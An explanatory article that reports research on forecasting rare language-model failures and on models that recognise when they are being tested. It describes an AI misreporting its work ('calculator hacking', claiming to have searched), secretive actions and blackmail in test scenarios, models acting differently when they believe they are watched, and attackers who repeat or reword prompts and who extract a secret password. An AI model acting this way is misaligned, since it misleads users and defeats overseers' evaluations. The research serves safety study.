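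They tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They defined a prompt's risk as the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they picked to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60. This extrapolation was only eightfold, far smaller than those in Jones and colleagues.

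Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. This may be partly because a language model wrote all the requests for each substance from a single instruction, so they were probably more alike than requests from real users.

Schwarzer and Niekum also deliberately changed the kind of request. They told a model to keep a password secret, made a forecast from the mildest attempts to extract it, and checked the forecast against stronger attempts. The squared error was 13.83, compared with 3.08 when the forecast and the check used the same mixture of attempts.

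Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its riskiest scores fall on the line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. But a model trained to improve a risk score may learn to fail in ways that the score does not measure. They therefore checked whether models had learned to leak the password later in the answer, and found no leaks in their sample.

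### People who search for failures

The forecasts treat requests as independent random draws, but an attacker who finds a promising request will repeat it, reword it and share it. If a request works only 1% of the time, sending it 300 times gives a 95% chance of at least one success. Angell and colleagues found that rewording requests, even without trying to get around the model's defences, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

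Developers can search for failures before release. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that a search shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely those failures are in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues add that a search may find failures too rare to matter, or miss important ones by looking in the wrong place. Developers need both the forecast, which covers ordinary users, and the search, which covers determined attackers.

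### Estimates before release and rates afterwards

OpenAI has compared pre-release estimates of how often a model misbehaves with the rates observed after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the older model's last reply and had the new model write another. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, in the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5 to GPT-5.4), from users who allow OpenAI to use their data.

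OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in its predicted rates. Across 60 pairs of model and behaviour, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The researchers fixed their final predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the simulation after the release. They made the predictions for earlier models retrospectively.

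These figures are less impressive than they look. Some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model, so a forecaster could get a high correlation just by assuming that nothing changes. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average.

The simulation was more useful when rates changed. It predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7. Three of that test's six errors concerned extremist content. No model produced any on those prompts, but the rate in real conversations rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8, and then rose to 4.6.

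The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so the requests matched real use and only the environment was simulated. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from the simulation, for example from tools that did not work as they do in the real product. With a perfectly simulated environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

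This suggests that, for these releases, changes in what users asked mattered less than changes in the test environment. But all the models belonged to one series and had similar uses, so the result may not apply to a model whose new abilities attract new kinds of request.

Outside evaluators do not have access to recent private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that the errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour involving agents and tools than for the others. WildChat contains few conversations of that type.

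Even with the private data, OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, such behaviour could still occur up to 5,000 times daily.

The upper limit on the rate of new kinds of misbehaviour was higher. Williams and colleagues found none in a sample of about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, but they could rule out only rates above about 1 in 35,000. They assumed that their automated search would reliably notice a new kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten kinds. Without these two assumptions, the rule of three would put the rate of any one kind below 1 in 230,000.

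### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would with users. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. In each group of conventional tests, it labelled 98.9 to 100% of the records as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

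In 62 to 76% of samples from tests of whether it would deceive or cheat, the model considered in its written reasoning, without being asked, how someone might be checking its work. It did so in 0.12% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that test prompts could be distinguished from ordinary ones using the internal activity of all six models it studied, with an AUC above 0.7.

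A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To check, researchers can suppress the internal activity associated with being tested and see whether the behaviour changes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to take harmful actions in some test scenarios. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that in a similar experiment on a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, suppression made the model more willing to help with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Changing a model's internal activity may have side effects, so these experiments do not perfectly isolate the effect of recognition.

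Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, which would make the two groups in such a comparison more alike. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may even behave worse in a test because it realises its actions have no real consequences.

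This makes it hard to interpret a low failure rate. OpenAI reported that a new training method reduced secretive actions in tests from 13% to 0.4% for its o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but warned that some of the improvement might have come from the models getting better at recognising tests. More tests of the same kind would not settle this. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, 3 million clean tests would put a very low upper limit on its failure rate in tests but provide little evidence about its failure rate with users.

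Some evaluators have decided not to report such results. Anthropic withheld the full results of three groups of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, for Claude Haiku 4.5. It explained that the model had often said it was in a test, and that it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.
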